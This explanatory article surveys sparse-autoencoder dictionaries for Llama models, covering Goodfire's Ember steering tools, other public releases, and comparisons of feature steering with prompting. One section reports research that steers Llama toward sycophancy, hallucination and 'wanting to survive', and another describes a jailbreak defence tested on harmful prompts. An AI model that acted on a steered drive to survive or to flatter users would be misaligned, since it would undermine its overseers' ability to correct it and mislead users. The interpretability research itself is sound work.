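Although Goodfire trained the 70B dictionary only on chat, it found clusters of features for cognitive biases, biomedical knowledge, programming and physics, and a large one for sounds and letters. Some features for very similar behaviours also lay close together, though the researchers hadn't checked whether their effects differed. Features for formatting tokens and for stock phrases, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date, often lay far from everything else on the map. The researchers suggest this is because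 activations on special tokens are unusually large, or because the model and the SAE have memorized text that appears in every chat.

### Searching by label

A user steering with a dictionary of this size first has to find the right feature. Goodfire had Claude label the features after showing it passages that activated each one to different degrees, not only the strongest examples. Goodfire then tested each label by having a language model use it to tell a passage that activated the feature from one that didn't. In a harder version, the model had to pick the right passage out of four, where the wrong options came from features with similar labels.

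The method worked poorly for features that are active on special tokens and punctuation, many of which are among the most influential. Claude tended to describe the token itself and miss what Llama had stored there about the conversation. For instance, if a feature on the marker that opens the assistant's turn makes Llama answer formally, its label might mention only the marker, and a search for "formal writing" would not find it.

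Text search compared the user's query with these labels by meaning. In an example for Llama 3 8B, Goodfire searched for animals such as whales and got five features, for whales, common animals, animal-related discussions, animal behaviour and wildlife. It then checked them on a two-line conversation in which the assistant explained that whales are cetaceans. The whale feature had an activation of about 2.5, the wildlife feature 0.6 and the other three zero. A relevant label therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature is active in a given conversation. The SDK could also report each feature's mean, maximum or total activation, or count the tokens on which it was active.

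Another function listed the features whose decoder directions were most similar to a given feature's. According to Goodfire's *Advanced Functionality*, the whale feature's nearest neighbours included features for coral reefs, elephants, naval warfare and swimming safety for children. Adding the whale direction to the residual stream also partly adds any direction that overlaps with it, so steering strongly toward whales could also introduce some of these subjects.

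### Comparing two sets of conversations

In contrastive search, the user supplied conversations that showed the desired behaviour and others that didn't, and the service returned the features that distinguished the two sets. According to Goodfire's *Accessing Features*, it produced two lists, one for steering toward each set.

Contrasting conversations was meant to find features that affected the behaviour. A single pair could be enough, but Goodfire found that a simple version of the method also returned many spurious features. It therefore had the user describe the goal in a few words, and reordered the results by how well their labels matched the description.

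Goodfire's own example shows how a spurious feature can get into the results. It compared two conversations that opened with the same greeting. In one, the assistant then offered to help, and in the other, the next message was a joke about an alligator in a vest. The top feature was for telling a joke or offering to tell one, as intended. The third was for the user's turn to speak. Goodfire had entered the joke as a second user message, so the conversations also differed in who was speaking. With only one pair of examples, the method can't separate the difference the user cares about from any others.

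### Gradient-based attribution

The preview found candidates by attribution, which estimates how much each feature affects the model's choice of a particular token. Before choosing, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Goodfire took the logit $\pi$ of the predicted token $\tau_t$, given the tokens before it, and subtracted the mean logit $\bar{\pi}$ over the vocabulary:

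$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attrib}} = \pi(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t}) - \bar{\pi}$$

It then calculated how fast this quantity changes with the activation $f_{i,p}$ of feature $i$ at each token position $p$, and added up the results over all positions:

$$s_i = \sum_p \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attrib}}}{\partial f_{i,p}}$$

The preview showed the user the features with the highest totals. This was much more reliable than taking only the largest value across positions or showing each position separately.

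Subtracting the mean filters out features that raise all logits equally. Suppose turning a feature up by one unit raises every logit by 2. The probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The feature would score 2 on the predicted token's logit alone, but subtracting the mean reduces its score to 0.

Such a feature would not have affected the token's log-probability either, but Goodfire found the log-probability's gradient confusing to interpret. That gradient gives credit both to features that raise the predicted token's logit and to features that lower its competitors' logits. When the mean logit is subtracted instead, lowering a single competitor's logit hardly changes the score. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so lowering one logit by 2 raises the score by less than 0.00002.

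Because the decoder is a weighted sum, each term in the total has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attrib}}}{\partial f_{i,p}} = \mathbf{d}_i \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{attrib}}}{\partial \mathbf{x}_p}$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which a small change to the residual stream would most favour the predicted token. A feature scores highly if its decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ points the same way. The feature's activation doesn't appear in the formula, so even an inactive feature can rank near the top. This is useful for steering, where the user wants to know what would happen if the feature were stronger. But the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and steering usually makes large ones, so a high-scoring feature is worth trying but may not work.

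Attribution also measures a feature's effect on only one output token at a time. A joke or a formal tone develops over many tokens, so the feature responsible may have little effect on any single one. Goodfire's *Quickstart* for Ember lists three ways to find features to edit: text search, contrastive search and an automatic method called Auto Steer.

### Setting a value by hand

After finding a feature, the user chose a number for it, typically between −1 and 1. The SDK sent this number to the server along with the feature's recorded maximum, which suggests that 1 stood for that maximum and 0.5 for half of it, as in the preview. Activations that the SDK read from the model were not limited to this range, and a feature for the Spanish greeting "hola" reached 3.9 on one token.

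The SDK had two modes, which match two of the operations described earlier. "Pin" clamped the feature at a fixed value. "Nudge", the default, added a chosen number to the feature's value, according to Goodfire's code for the SDK. However, *Advanced Functionality*, part of Goodfire's documentation, describes nudging as amplifying a feature where it is already present, which would make it a kind of multiplication.

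The documented results fit addition better than multiplication. When Goodfire nudged the joke feature by 0.5 and asked Llama 3 8B about the moon, the model opened with a joke about the moon visiting a doctor. Multiplying the feature's activation would have had no effect if the feature was inactive on this ordinary question. The code that altered Llama ran on Goodfire's servers, so the SDK alone isn't enough to confirm the method.

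The reply about the moon also gave its distance as about 2,000 miles, which is close to the moon's diameter but less than a hundredth of the real distance. Goodfire's example doesn't include an unsteered answer, so the mistake may be unrelated to the joke feature.

When pinning a feature, the user could also write "true" or "false" instead of a number. The code converted "true" to 0.5 and "false" to −0.3. Writing "false" therefore pushed the model in the opposite direction, which is a stronger intervention than ablation.

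Edits could also depend on what was happening in the conversation. In one of Goodfire's examples, a question about whales activated the whale feature, which made the model talk like a pirate, while a question about squids got a normal answer. A user could describe the condition in words and have Ember choose the features to monitor. Ember could also stop generating if a feature's activation rose above a threshold.

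Goodfire used a conditional edit to defend against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. When features indicated a jailbreak attempt, the edit turned up a feature for refusing. Goodfire tested this on prompts from StrongREJECT, a collection of harmful requests, and reports a drastic increase in robustness with no effect on performance, though its launch post gives no figures. If the condition rarely triggers by mistake, the edit leaves ordinary conversations mostly unchanged.

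### How Auto Steer worked

Ember's users had tens of thousands of features to choose from, and had to find a suitable strength for each one they picked. Auto Steer, which Goodfire offered as a beta version, did both from a short instruction such as "be funny". Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, describe how it worked:

1. It generated pairs of contrasting examples, some that showed the requested behaviour and some that didn't.
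2. It ran them through Goodfire's dictionary and looked for features that distinguished the two groups.
3. It optimized the values to give those features.
4. It returned a short list of edits, each with a feature's identifier and a number, which the user could apply to the model.

Auto Steer was thus a form of contrastive search in which the service wrote the examples and chose the strengths. If all the edits are additions, they combine into one vector that goes into the residual stream at every token:

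$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen features and $\alpha_i$ is the amount added along feature $i$'s direction. Auto Steer kept a few labeled directions, so a user could read the list, remove an edit that looked irrelevant and try again. A vector made by subtracting the two groups' average activations would instead include every difference between them.

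Combining features makes the strength harder to judge. Three equal changes produce a vector about 1.7 times as long as any one of them if their directions are at right angles, and 3 times as long if the directions coincide. A list with several features for humour might therefore push the model much harder than you would expect from the individual numbers. This could be one reason Auto Steer lowered coherence and accuracy in an independent test by Sprejer and colleagues. Sprejer's *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which reports earlier experiments from January 2025, suggests adding a penalty for loss of fluency to the optimization in step 3.

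### What Goodfire learned from steering

Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire's researchers suspect that the model represents some concepts across several layers. An SAE at layer 19 can only find the part that the model has written to the residual stream by then. If later layers write the rest, changing the feature leaves much of the concept untouched. Goodfire didn't test this. It also conjectures that a feature can have an accurate label but an undertrained decoder direction, which would produce the same pattern.

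The researchers also noticed groups of "echo" features that seem to respond to the same text. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage such duplicates. Two features with the same direction, each active at 0.5, contribute as much to the reconstruction as one feature active at 1, and they add the same penalty.

Strengthening one of a behaviour's echo features was normally enough to produce the behaviour, but suppressing it often required setting several of them to negative values. Duplication explains part of this, because removing one of two active features leaves the other in place. If the two features have identical directions, though, duplication can't be the whole explanation, because setting one to −0.5 would exactly cancel the other at 0.5. Goodfire's researchers point to self-repair, in which later layers restore what an intervention removed. Those layers might amplify a strengthened feature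 and rebuild a suppressed one.

To make Llama 3 8B unfunny, Goodfire nudged three features down by 0.4, two for jokes and one for requests for entertainment, and then asked the model for a joke. The reply expressed delight at sharing one, but its line about making wishes come true with magic dust had no punchline. Goodfire counted this as a success. The steering had removed the humour, but the model still responded to the prompt as a request for a joke.

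In Goodfire's experience with the 70B model, steering works best with narrower and sparser dictionaries than usual, near the middle of the model. Classifiers, which use feature activations to sort texts into categories, probably do better with wider dictionaries near the beginning or end. Goodfire had built one classifier for the mood of financial news that was right 75% of the time, using three features of Llama 3.1 8B that covered partial ownership stakes, gradual improvement and business expansion.

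Feature splitting may explain this tension. A wide dictionary's more specific features give a classifier finer distinctions, but steering just one of them may change only part of a concept. Goodfire gives no scores to support its preference, and a lower L0 had no consistent advantage in the comparison of 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries on jailbreak prompts. The best choice may depend on the behaviour.

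Goodfire also found that stronger steering could make Llama less factually accurate. In a demonstration of pirate speech, for example, the model's statements about the Andromeda Galaxy became less reliable. Goodfire's researchers didn't know why steering had this effect.

### What Goodfire filtered out

McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour before releasing the dictionaries. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which Goodfire traces to some of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Ember also filtered users' prompts and the model's replies.

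If each dictionary started with 65,536 features, Goodfire removed nearly 20,000 from the 8B dictionary and about 2,300 from the 70B one. Both numbers include dead features, which have no use in steering, so the gap doesn't show that the smaller model had more harmful features.

Llama can still represent a concept after the corresponding feature is removed from the dictionary. When the model processes a description of a crime, what the missing feature would have represented may end up in the reconstruction error, which the steering procedure adds back unchanged. The model can still write about the crime, but the user can't see or control that part of its activity. This makes harmful behaviour harder to study, and a search that finds no feature for a harmful concept doesn't show that the model lacks that concept. Goodfire offered the removed features to safety researchers on request.

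### What researchers can still use

In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice to its posts about the preview and the 70B map to say that it had deprecated the demo and the API, meaning it no longer supports them. In September 2026 its Hugging Face page still listed the weights for both dictionaries, unchanged since January 11, 2025. It listed no dictionary for Llama 3 8B, the model in the original preview.

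Goodfire's model cards, *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19* and *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, place the dictionaries under Meta's community licences for the two models. These let people use, modify and redistribute the material for free, including commercially, as long as they follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Companies whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the Llama model came out need separate permission. These terms are more restrictive than Llama Scope's Apache licence.

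Goodfire published the weights without the feature labels, which it kept in Ember. The model cards still direct readers to the Ember SDK for the labels. Someone who downloads a dictionary today gets numbered features and has to write new labels or find them elsewhere.

Auto Steer is also hard to replace, because it ran on Goodfire's service. To repeat an experiment that used it, a researcher needs the list of edits it produced at the time. The SDK could save that list to a file, including each feature's number in the dictionary and its recorded maximum. If the open dictionary uses the same numbering, the researcher can rebuild the edits by hand from that file.

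Neuronpedia now offers much of what Ember did for the 70B model. Its *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced support for Goodfire's dictionary in November 2025, with steering available from November 22. Users can browse the features, see which ones are active on their own text and steer the model without running it themselves. Developers can do the same through an API, using the model name `llama3.3-70b-it` and the dictionary name `50-resid-post-gf`. A request for activations can include up to four prompts of 256 tokens each. When a user steers the model, Neuronpedia returns both the ordinary and steered outputs, which makes it easier to see what the feature changed.

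The labels on Neuronpedia are new. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite generated the one for feature 65430, "tutorials and examples", and the examples on that feature's page come from 10,000 excerpts of LMSYS-Chat-1M, each 128 tokens long. A feature may therefore have a different label there than in a study that used Ember, so its number is a safer way to identify it.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is small enough to run on a single graphics card, so researchers can use Goodfire's dictionary for it directly. Neuronpedia has a separate layer 19 dictionary for this model, which it credits to the researcher Andy Arditi. That dictionary has about 131,000 features, and its feature numbers don't correspond to Goodfire's.

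## Which dictionaries exist for the small Llama 3.2 models, and who else has released some?

Arditi's dictionary is one of several that individuals and small groups have trained for Llama 3 models. Some of the others cover the two small Llama 3.2 models, which take much less compute to work with. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, both half the size of those in Llama 3.1 8B.

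### Two releases for Llama 3.2 1B

qresearch's *Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct-SAE-l9* follows Goodfire's approach most closely. It covers layer 9 of the instruct model, a little over halfway through the stack, and its training text was LMSYS-Chat-1M, the chat logs that Goodfire used. The final L0 was 63. The whole training run fitted on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card sold for gaming. qresearch released the weights under the Apache licence with a notebook for trying them out, but reports no tests of reconstruction, interpretability or steering. The L0 alone doesn't help much here, since 63 meaningless features per token would give the same figure.

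Another release, *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs (layers 0–15)*, has a dictionary for every layer of the same model. Each has 32,768 features and uses TopK with $K = 32$. The full set is about 8 gigabytes, so a student could download it and compare how features change across layers. This release also includes no steering results.

### Training on whole conversations

The most thoroughly tested Llama 3.2 dictionaries come from *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models* (2025), in which Li, Ye and colleagues argue that the usual way of preparing text suits base models but not instruct models. Researchers normally join many documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, such as 2,048 tokens. One block might contain the end of a conversation about cooking and the start of one about Python. Attention lets the Python tokens draw on the cooking tokens, so the SAE learns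 from activations that neither conversation would produce by itself.

Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST) instead puts each conversation into the model's chat format and runs it through the model separately, cutting it off only after 8,192 tokens. The resulting activations go into a buffer that mixes vectors from many conversations, so the SAE still trains on varied batches.

Li and colleagues compared FAST with two baselines that use blocks. One trains on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on the same data as FAST, about 4.8 million conversations and instruction examples from five public collections. Every SAE trained on about 41 million tokens, which is very little for an SAE.

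The researchers released 240 SAEs, which matches the number of combinations of model, layer, width, activation function and training method in the study. If there is one SAE for each combination, 72 are for the two Llama 3.2 models, including 24 trained with FAST. The others are for Llama 3.1 8B and four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

To measure interpretability, they gave GPT-4o the five texts that activated each feature most and asked it for a score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 requires a clear pattern with at most two exceptions. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share of features that scored this well was:

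- 7.0% with blocks of general text
- 10.2% with blocks of chat and instruction data
- 21.1% with FAST

Switching to chat data added about 3 percentage points, and keeping the conversations separate added another 11. Nearly four in five FAST features still scored 3 or lower. The five texts that activate a feature most strongly also don't show what activates it more weakly.

A revised version of the paper, *Breaking the Block* (2025), adds tests of why FAST works. Its advantage might have come from having longer contexts than the baselines, so the researchers trained a version for Llama 3.1 8B with the baselines' limit of 2,048 tokens. It reconstructed activations almost as well as the original. In another test, putting 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation lowered the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients from 0.50 to 0.28 at the start of training. Both results support the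 idea that the baselines do worse because of unrelated text, though neither test measured interpretability again.

### Reconstruction, and a question about sparsity

FAST helped most on the special tokens of the chat format. At layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B, the narrower JumpReLU dictionary had about a third less error overall than the baseline trained on the same data, and its error on special tokens was about one twentieth of the baseline's. This fits Goodfire's conjecture about the importance of these tokens.

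The study's measurements also give some support to Goodfire's preference for chat data. At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, replacing the real activations with reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 11.5% when the dictionary was trained on general text. The loss changed by 0.15% when the dictionary was trained on blocks of chat data, and by 0.01% when it was trained with FAST. The test favoured the last two dictionaries because it used conversations from the same collection as the chat training data.

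*Breaking the Block* reports results that are exceptions to its claim that FAST is consistently better. At layer 4 of the 3B model, the narrower JumpReLU dictionary trained with FAST had about 23 times the error of the one trained on blocks of the same data.

At layer 12 of the 3B model, the error of FAST's ReLU dictionary was more than 6,000 times that of its JumpReLU dictionary of the same width. A higher L0, the number of features active per token, lowers the error, so a gap this large suggests that the JumpReLU dictionaries have a far higher L0 than Llama Scope's 50 or so. The interpretability scores also come from the JumpReLU dictionaries. All three training methods used the same sparsity penalty, but that doesn't guarantee the same L0, so part of FAST's advantage in reconstruction could come from a difference in sparsity. It's worth measuring L0 before using these dictionaries.

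### Steering the start of a turn

Li and colleagues ran their steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, not on either Llama 3.2 model. They used 1,000 prompts to choose features that were highly active on the chat format's special tokens, and 10 other prompts for testing. For Llama, they chose the feature with the highest activation on the marker that opens each turn's header. They added its decoder direction to the residual stream at strengths from 15 to 200. The decoder directions have length 1, as in Llama Scope.

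Moderate steering made some replies more detailed and relevant, while strengths above 100 led to repetition. The prompts included a misspelled French request for a cover letter and a question in Chinese about the difference between a hammer and a magnet. Llama improved slightly, and only at strengths of about 15 to 25. Qwen improved more, and on some prompts the improvement continued up to strengths of 50 or 100.

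The two scales aren't equivalent, though, because the chosen feature normally peaked at about 4.4 in Llama and 40 in Qwen. A strength of 25 is nearly six times the usual peak in Llama but less than two-thirds of it in Qwen.

*Breaking the Block* concludes that these features encode essential reasoning abilities. The evidence is thin because it consists of example replies to a few prompts, without success rates or a comparison with random directions of the same length. Any moderate disturbance at the start of a turn might lengthen a model's answer, and a reader could mistake the longer answer for a better one.

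### Paul Pauls's training pipeline

In November 2024 the developer Paul Pauls published a complete set of tools for training and studying an SAE on Llama 3.2 3B, a self-funded side project meant to reproduce work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to SourcePulse's summary of the project, *llama3_interpretability_sae*, Pauls released the code, a trained SAE and 3.2 terabytes of saved activations. Pauls trained the SAE on activations recorded one sentence at a time from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, then used Claude 3.5 to look for patterns in the sentences that activated each feature most.

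The project also included an interface for steering. SourcePulse describes the results as inconsistent and not particularly strong, and adds that the dataset was smaller than those in comparable academic work. None of the other Llama 3.2 releases covered here came with steering results.

When asked in *Show HN* how to judge whether one SAE is better than another, PaulPauls replied that researchers hadn't settled on the best measures, so the first release took a simple approach. Pauls has since archived the repository, according to RepositoryStats' *PaulPauls / llama3_interpretability_sae*, so it no longer accepts changes.

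### Other dictionaries for the 8B models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has trained several sets of dictionaries on web text. The widest, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-64x*, covers the residual stream and MLP at layers 23 and 29 of the base model. Each dictionary has 262,144 features, twice as many as the wide ones in Llama Scope. The training sample from RedPajama v2 had about 8.5 billion tokens, more than 200 times as many as the FAST study used.

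These dictionaries use a version of TopK called MultiTopK, which trains the SAE to reconstruct activations with more than one value of $K$. An ordinary TopK dictionary works best with the $K$ used in training. With MultiTopK, the user can choose a different $K$ after training, for example a small one for a short description of a text or a larger one for more accurate reconstruction.

EleutherAI also has an earlier set for the same model, *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x*, which lacks this option. In its set for the base version of Llama 3 8B, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, only the layer 24 dictionary had finished training, and the others were early checkpoints from a run still in progress.

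None of these pages reports steering results. Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* lets users browse the features of the widest set, but it hadn't enabled live inference, which steering on the site would require. EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduces intervention scoring, which evaluates a feature by whether changing it has an effect that people can understand. The method could explain some features that methods based on activating texts had missed.

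Andy Arditi's set for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has residual stream dictionaries at every fourth layer from 3 to 27. EleutherAI's researchers found that SAEs on nearby layers learn very similar features, so a user may lose little by not having dictionaries for the layers in between. A researcher can use the seven layers to test whether steering a concept works better early or late in the model, which Goodfire's single dictionary doesn't allow. Neuronpedia links to examples of steering with Arditi's set. Others have used it to make Llama talk about the Eiffel Tower, and Arditi has used it to search for features behind misaligned personas.

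Julius Han's dictionary is for the older Llama 3 8B Instruct. Neuronpedia lists it as *Gated SAE for Llama3-8B-Instruct*, with 65,536 features at layer 25, and says it was trained on OpenWebText. A gated SAE uses one calculation to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how strongly. An L1 penalty shrinks feature strengths less in this design because it no longer acts on them directly.

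### Using a dictionary to clean up a steering vector

Han's dictionary is the basis of a method that combines features with an ordinary steering vector. Such a vector, made by subtracting average activations, also picks up accidental differences when there are few examples. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, try to remove these by reading feature labels. Their method has five steps:

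1. Make an ordinary steering vector $\mathbf{v}_{\text{diff}}$ from 50 pairs of examples, which answer the same question with and without the desired behaviour.
2. Find the features that are more active on the examples with the behaviour. There were about 112 on average.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini read their labels and decide which are relevant. It kept about 8 and rejected 104.
4. Combine the rejected features' decoder directions into a noise vector $\mathbf{v}_{\text{noise}}$, with more weight on the more active ones.
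5. Search the rest of the dictionary for features with labels similar to the relevant ones, and average their directions into $\mathbf{v}_{\text{useful}}$. This added about 10 features.

The final vector is

$$\mathbf{v} = \alpha_1\mathbf{v}_{\text{diff}} - \alpha_2\mathbf{v}_{\text{noise}} + \alpha_3\mathbf{v}_{\text{useful}}$$

and the method adds it to the residual stream at every token. The strengths $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are set separately for each behaviour.

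Wang and colleagues tested five behaviours: sycophancy (agreeing with the user), corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preferring small immediate rewards, and wanting to survive. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge the answers to 50 open-ended questions about each behaviour. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each one.

| Method | Sycophancy | Corrigibility | Hallucination | Immediate reward | Survival | Average |
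|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2 | 88 | 2 | 24 | 72 | 37.6 |
| SAE features chosen by activation | 4 | 86 | 6 | 26 | 74 | 39.2 |
| Ordinary steering vector | 20 | 86 | 10 | 34 | 78 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 94 | 10 | 38 | 80 | 46.4 |
| Refined vector | 34 | 98 | 18 | 44 | 88 | 56.4 |

Removing the noise raised the ordinary vector's average by 3.6 points, and adding the extra features raised it by 7.2. The second figure is more informative about the dictionary because those features came from searching the labels rather than from the training examples. On the survival questions, the method needed more than about five features to work well and did best with 15 to 20. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' suspicion that changing a single feature is often not enough.

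The gains are probably smaller than those in the table. For corrigibility, the researchers show results for 25 combinations of the strengths $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$, with success rates from 86% to 98%, and the table gives the highest. The average over all 25 is 90.4%, which is only about 2 percentage points above no steering and below the 94% for fine-tuning. The researchers also seem to have used the same questions for tuning and testing. It would be fairer to choose the strengths on one set of questions and report the results on another.

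### The releases compared

Dashes mark missing figures. The rows for Li and colleagues describe only the FAST dictionaries.

| Release | Model | Layers | Features | L0 | Training text | Steering tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qresearch | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 9 | — | 63 | LMSYS-Chat-1M | None reported |
| *Llama 3.2 1B SAEs* | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0–15 | 32,768 | 32 | — | None reported |
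| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 4, 9, 14 | 16,384 or 32,768 | — | Chat and instructions | No |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 4, 12, 20 | 24,576 or 49,152 | — | Chat and instructions | No |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4, 12, 18, 20, 25 | 32,768 | — | Chat and instructions | Yes, on 10 prompts |
| Pauls | Llama 3.2 3B | — | — | — | OpenWebText | Yes, with weak results |
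| EleutherAI, 64x | Llama 3.1 8B base | 23, 29 | 262,144 | Adjustable | RedPajama v2 | None reported |
| Arditi | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 | About 131,000 at layer 19 | — | — | Yes |
| Han | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25 | 65,536 | — | OpenWebText | Yes, as part of a refined vector |

The small models are most useful for learning the technique and for experiments that require many training runs. Training dozens of dictionaries to compare training texts or activation functions takes much less compute on Llama 3.2 1B than on an 8B model. Researchers could also use the set that covers all 16 layers to test, with little compute, which layer is best for steering.

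For someone who mainly wants to change what a model writes, the 8B models are a safer choice for now. No Llama 3.2 release reports how often steering has the intended effect or how much it harms the rest of the output. Small models may be harder to steer, but Pauls's weak results could also come from the limited training data, the sentence-by-sentence processing or the choice of features.

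## Does steering a Llama feature work better than asking in the prompt?

To make Llama mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, a user can find the right feature in a dictionary and tune its strength, or add one sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. In most direct comparisons on the instruct models, prompting has given better results overall than steering. Steering sometimes changes the behaviour more, but it also damages the rest of the answer. It has beaten prompting mainly at making a model continue a text less toxically or more emotionally.

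### How facts decay under steering

Goodfire's pirate-speech demonstration shows the damage from steering on a single question. The company asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while raising the value of one feature, and had Claude rate each reply from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style. A strength of 1 on Ember's scale seems to mean the feature's recorded maximum.

| Strength | Style | Facts |
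|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few touches of pirate speech | No errors noted |
| 0.6 | Full pirate speech | Mostly right, except the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Full pirate speech | Many wrong, with nautical units such as knots and far smaller numbers |
| 1.4 | Full pirate speech | All wrong |

Claude's rating jumped at a strength of about 0.5, where the style changed completely, and was still high at 1.4. Goodfire hadn't asked Claude to check the facts. Its researchers think a separate score for accuracy could fix this problem, but they warn that AI judges may miss other problems, so people still need to read the replies.

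Goodfire didn't show what Llama would write if a prompt asked for pirate speech, so we can't tell from this demonstration whether prompting would have kept the facts intact. Some of the errors may come from the role itself, since a model playing a sailor might switch to nautical units whether it was steered or prompted.

### Finding a strength for the Eiffel Tower

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) compared steering with prompting much more systematically, aiming to recreate Golden Gate Claude with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Arditi's dictionaries. At layer 15, Louapre found one clear feature for the tower, number 21576. It is active on about 7 tokens in 100,000, and its highest recorded activation is 4.77.

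In the first trials, on Neuronpedia, the right strength depended heavily on the question. With 8 units added, Llama answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and with 11 it produced gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect with 8 units and clearly mentioned the tower with 11.

Louapre then looked for the best single strength by testing a range of values on 50 prompts. If the feature's direction has length 1, the strength can be compared directly with the length of the residual stream. In this model, that length grows roughly in line with depth and is about equal to the layer number, so it is about 15 at layer 15. The results fell into three ranges:

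- Below 5, the model behaved almost as if nobody had steered it.
- Between 5 and 10, references to the tower appeared, while fluency and instruction following dropped abruptly. Most of the change came between 7 and 9.
- Above 10, the references disappeared again, and the replies broke down into strings such as "E E E E E".

Louapre's best steering value for the Eiffel Tower feature was 8.5, a little over half the activation's typical length and about 1.8 times the feature's recorded maximum. Templeton and colleagues had often clamped Claude's features at 5 to 10 times their maximum. The same multiples for the Eiffel Tower feature would be 24 to 48, or about 1.6 to 3.2 times the activation's typical length. Louapre found that values above 20 almost always produced gibberish, and couldn't explain why such high multiples had worked in Claude. Perhaps the Golden Gate Bridge feature's maximum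 was much smaller relative to the length of Claude's activations, but outsiders can't check this without the model's weights.

Strengths may not be comparable even within Llama Scope, although He and colleagues describe rescaling all its decoder directions to length 1. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports lengths from 0.87 to 2.14 in the wide Llama Scope dictionary for layer 15. Multiplying those directions by 8.5 would move the residual stream by 7.4 to 18.2 units. In Louapre's experiment, a shift at the low end of that range had a moderate effect, while one at the high end produced gibberish. Anyone who steers with the downloaded files should measure each direction's length and report it along with the strength.

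### The harmonic mean

To compare steering with prompting, Louapre needed a score that rewards both mentioning the tower and answering well. The method comes from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods on Gemma 2. An LLM judge, in this case OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

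$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

If any of the three is zero, $H$ is zero.

Suppose an unsteered model gives a good answer about starting a business but doesn't mention the tower. It scores 0, 2 and 2, for an ordinary average of 1.33. A steered reply that mentions the tower awkwardly and scores 1 on everything averages 1, so someone who chose the steering strength by the ordinary average would choose not to steer. The harmonic mean reverses the order, giving 0 to the unsteered reply and $3/(1+1+1) = 1$ to the steered one. A reply that scores 1, 2 and 2 gets $3/(1+0.5+0.5) = 1.5$.

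For the main test, Louapre used 400 everyday requests from AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for testing chat models, none of which had been used for tuning. One model had the feature raised by 8.5, while the other had a system prompt that required a recognisable reference to the Eiffel Tower in every response, whatever the topic.

The steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model did better on all three, with a fluency of 1.55. The average harmonic mean was 0.44 with steering and 1.67 with the prompt. Scores varied a lot between requests, but with 400 replies per method, even a difference of 0.14 standard deviations would have been statistically significant.

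The figure of 0.44 is lower than the harmonic mean of the three averages, about 1.0, because Louapre calculated $H$ for each reply and then averaged the results. Each score is 0, 1 or 2, so $H$ is 0 for a reply with any zero and at least 1 for the rest. An average of 0.44 therefore means that at least 56% of the steered replies scored zero on something, though some were acceptable. Louapre elsewhere puts the share of prompts with a zero at about 20%, which presumably refers to the improved versions described below.

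The test favoured prompting, because the system prompt asked for exactly what the judge was checking. Raising the feature isn't an instruction to include a reference in an otherwise normal answer, and it may instead make Llama claim to be the tower. The judge was also strict, sometimes giving no credit for mentions of Paris or a large metal structure. But Louapre noticed that the prompted model tended to mention the tower as if only to meet the requirement. That might not satisfy a user who wanted the tower to influence the whole conversation.

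### Clamping, repetition and more features

Louapre found that clamping the feature at 8.5, instead of adding 8.5 to it, produced more references to the tower without harming the other scores. The two methods differ only on tokens where the feature is already active, for instance after Llama has written about the tower. If the feature is at its recorded maximum of 4.77, adding 8.5 takes it to about 13.3, well into the range that produced gibberish, while clamping holds it at 8.5.

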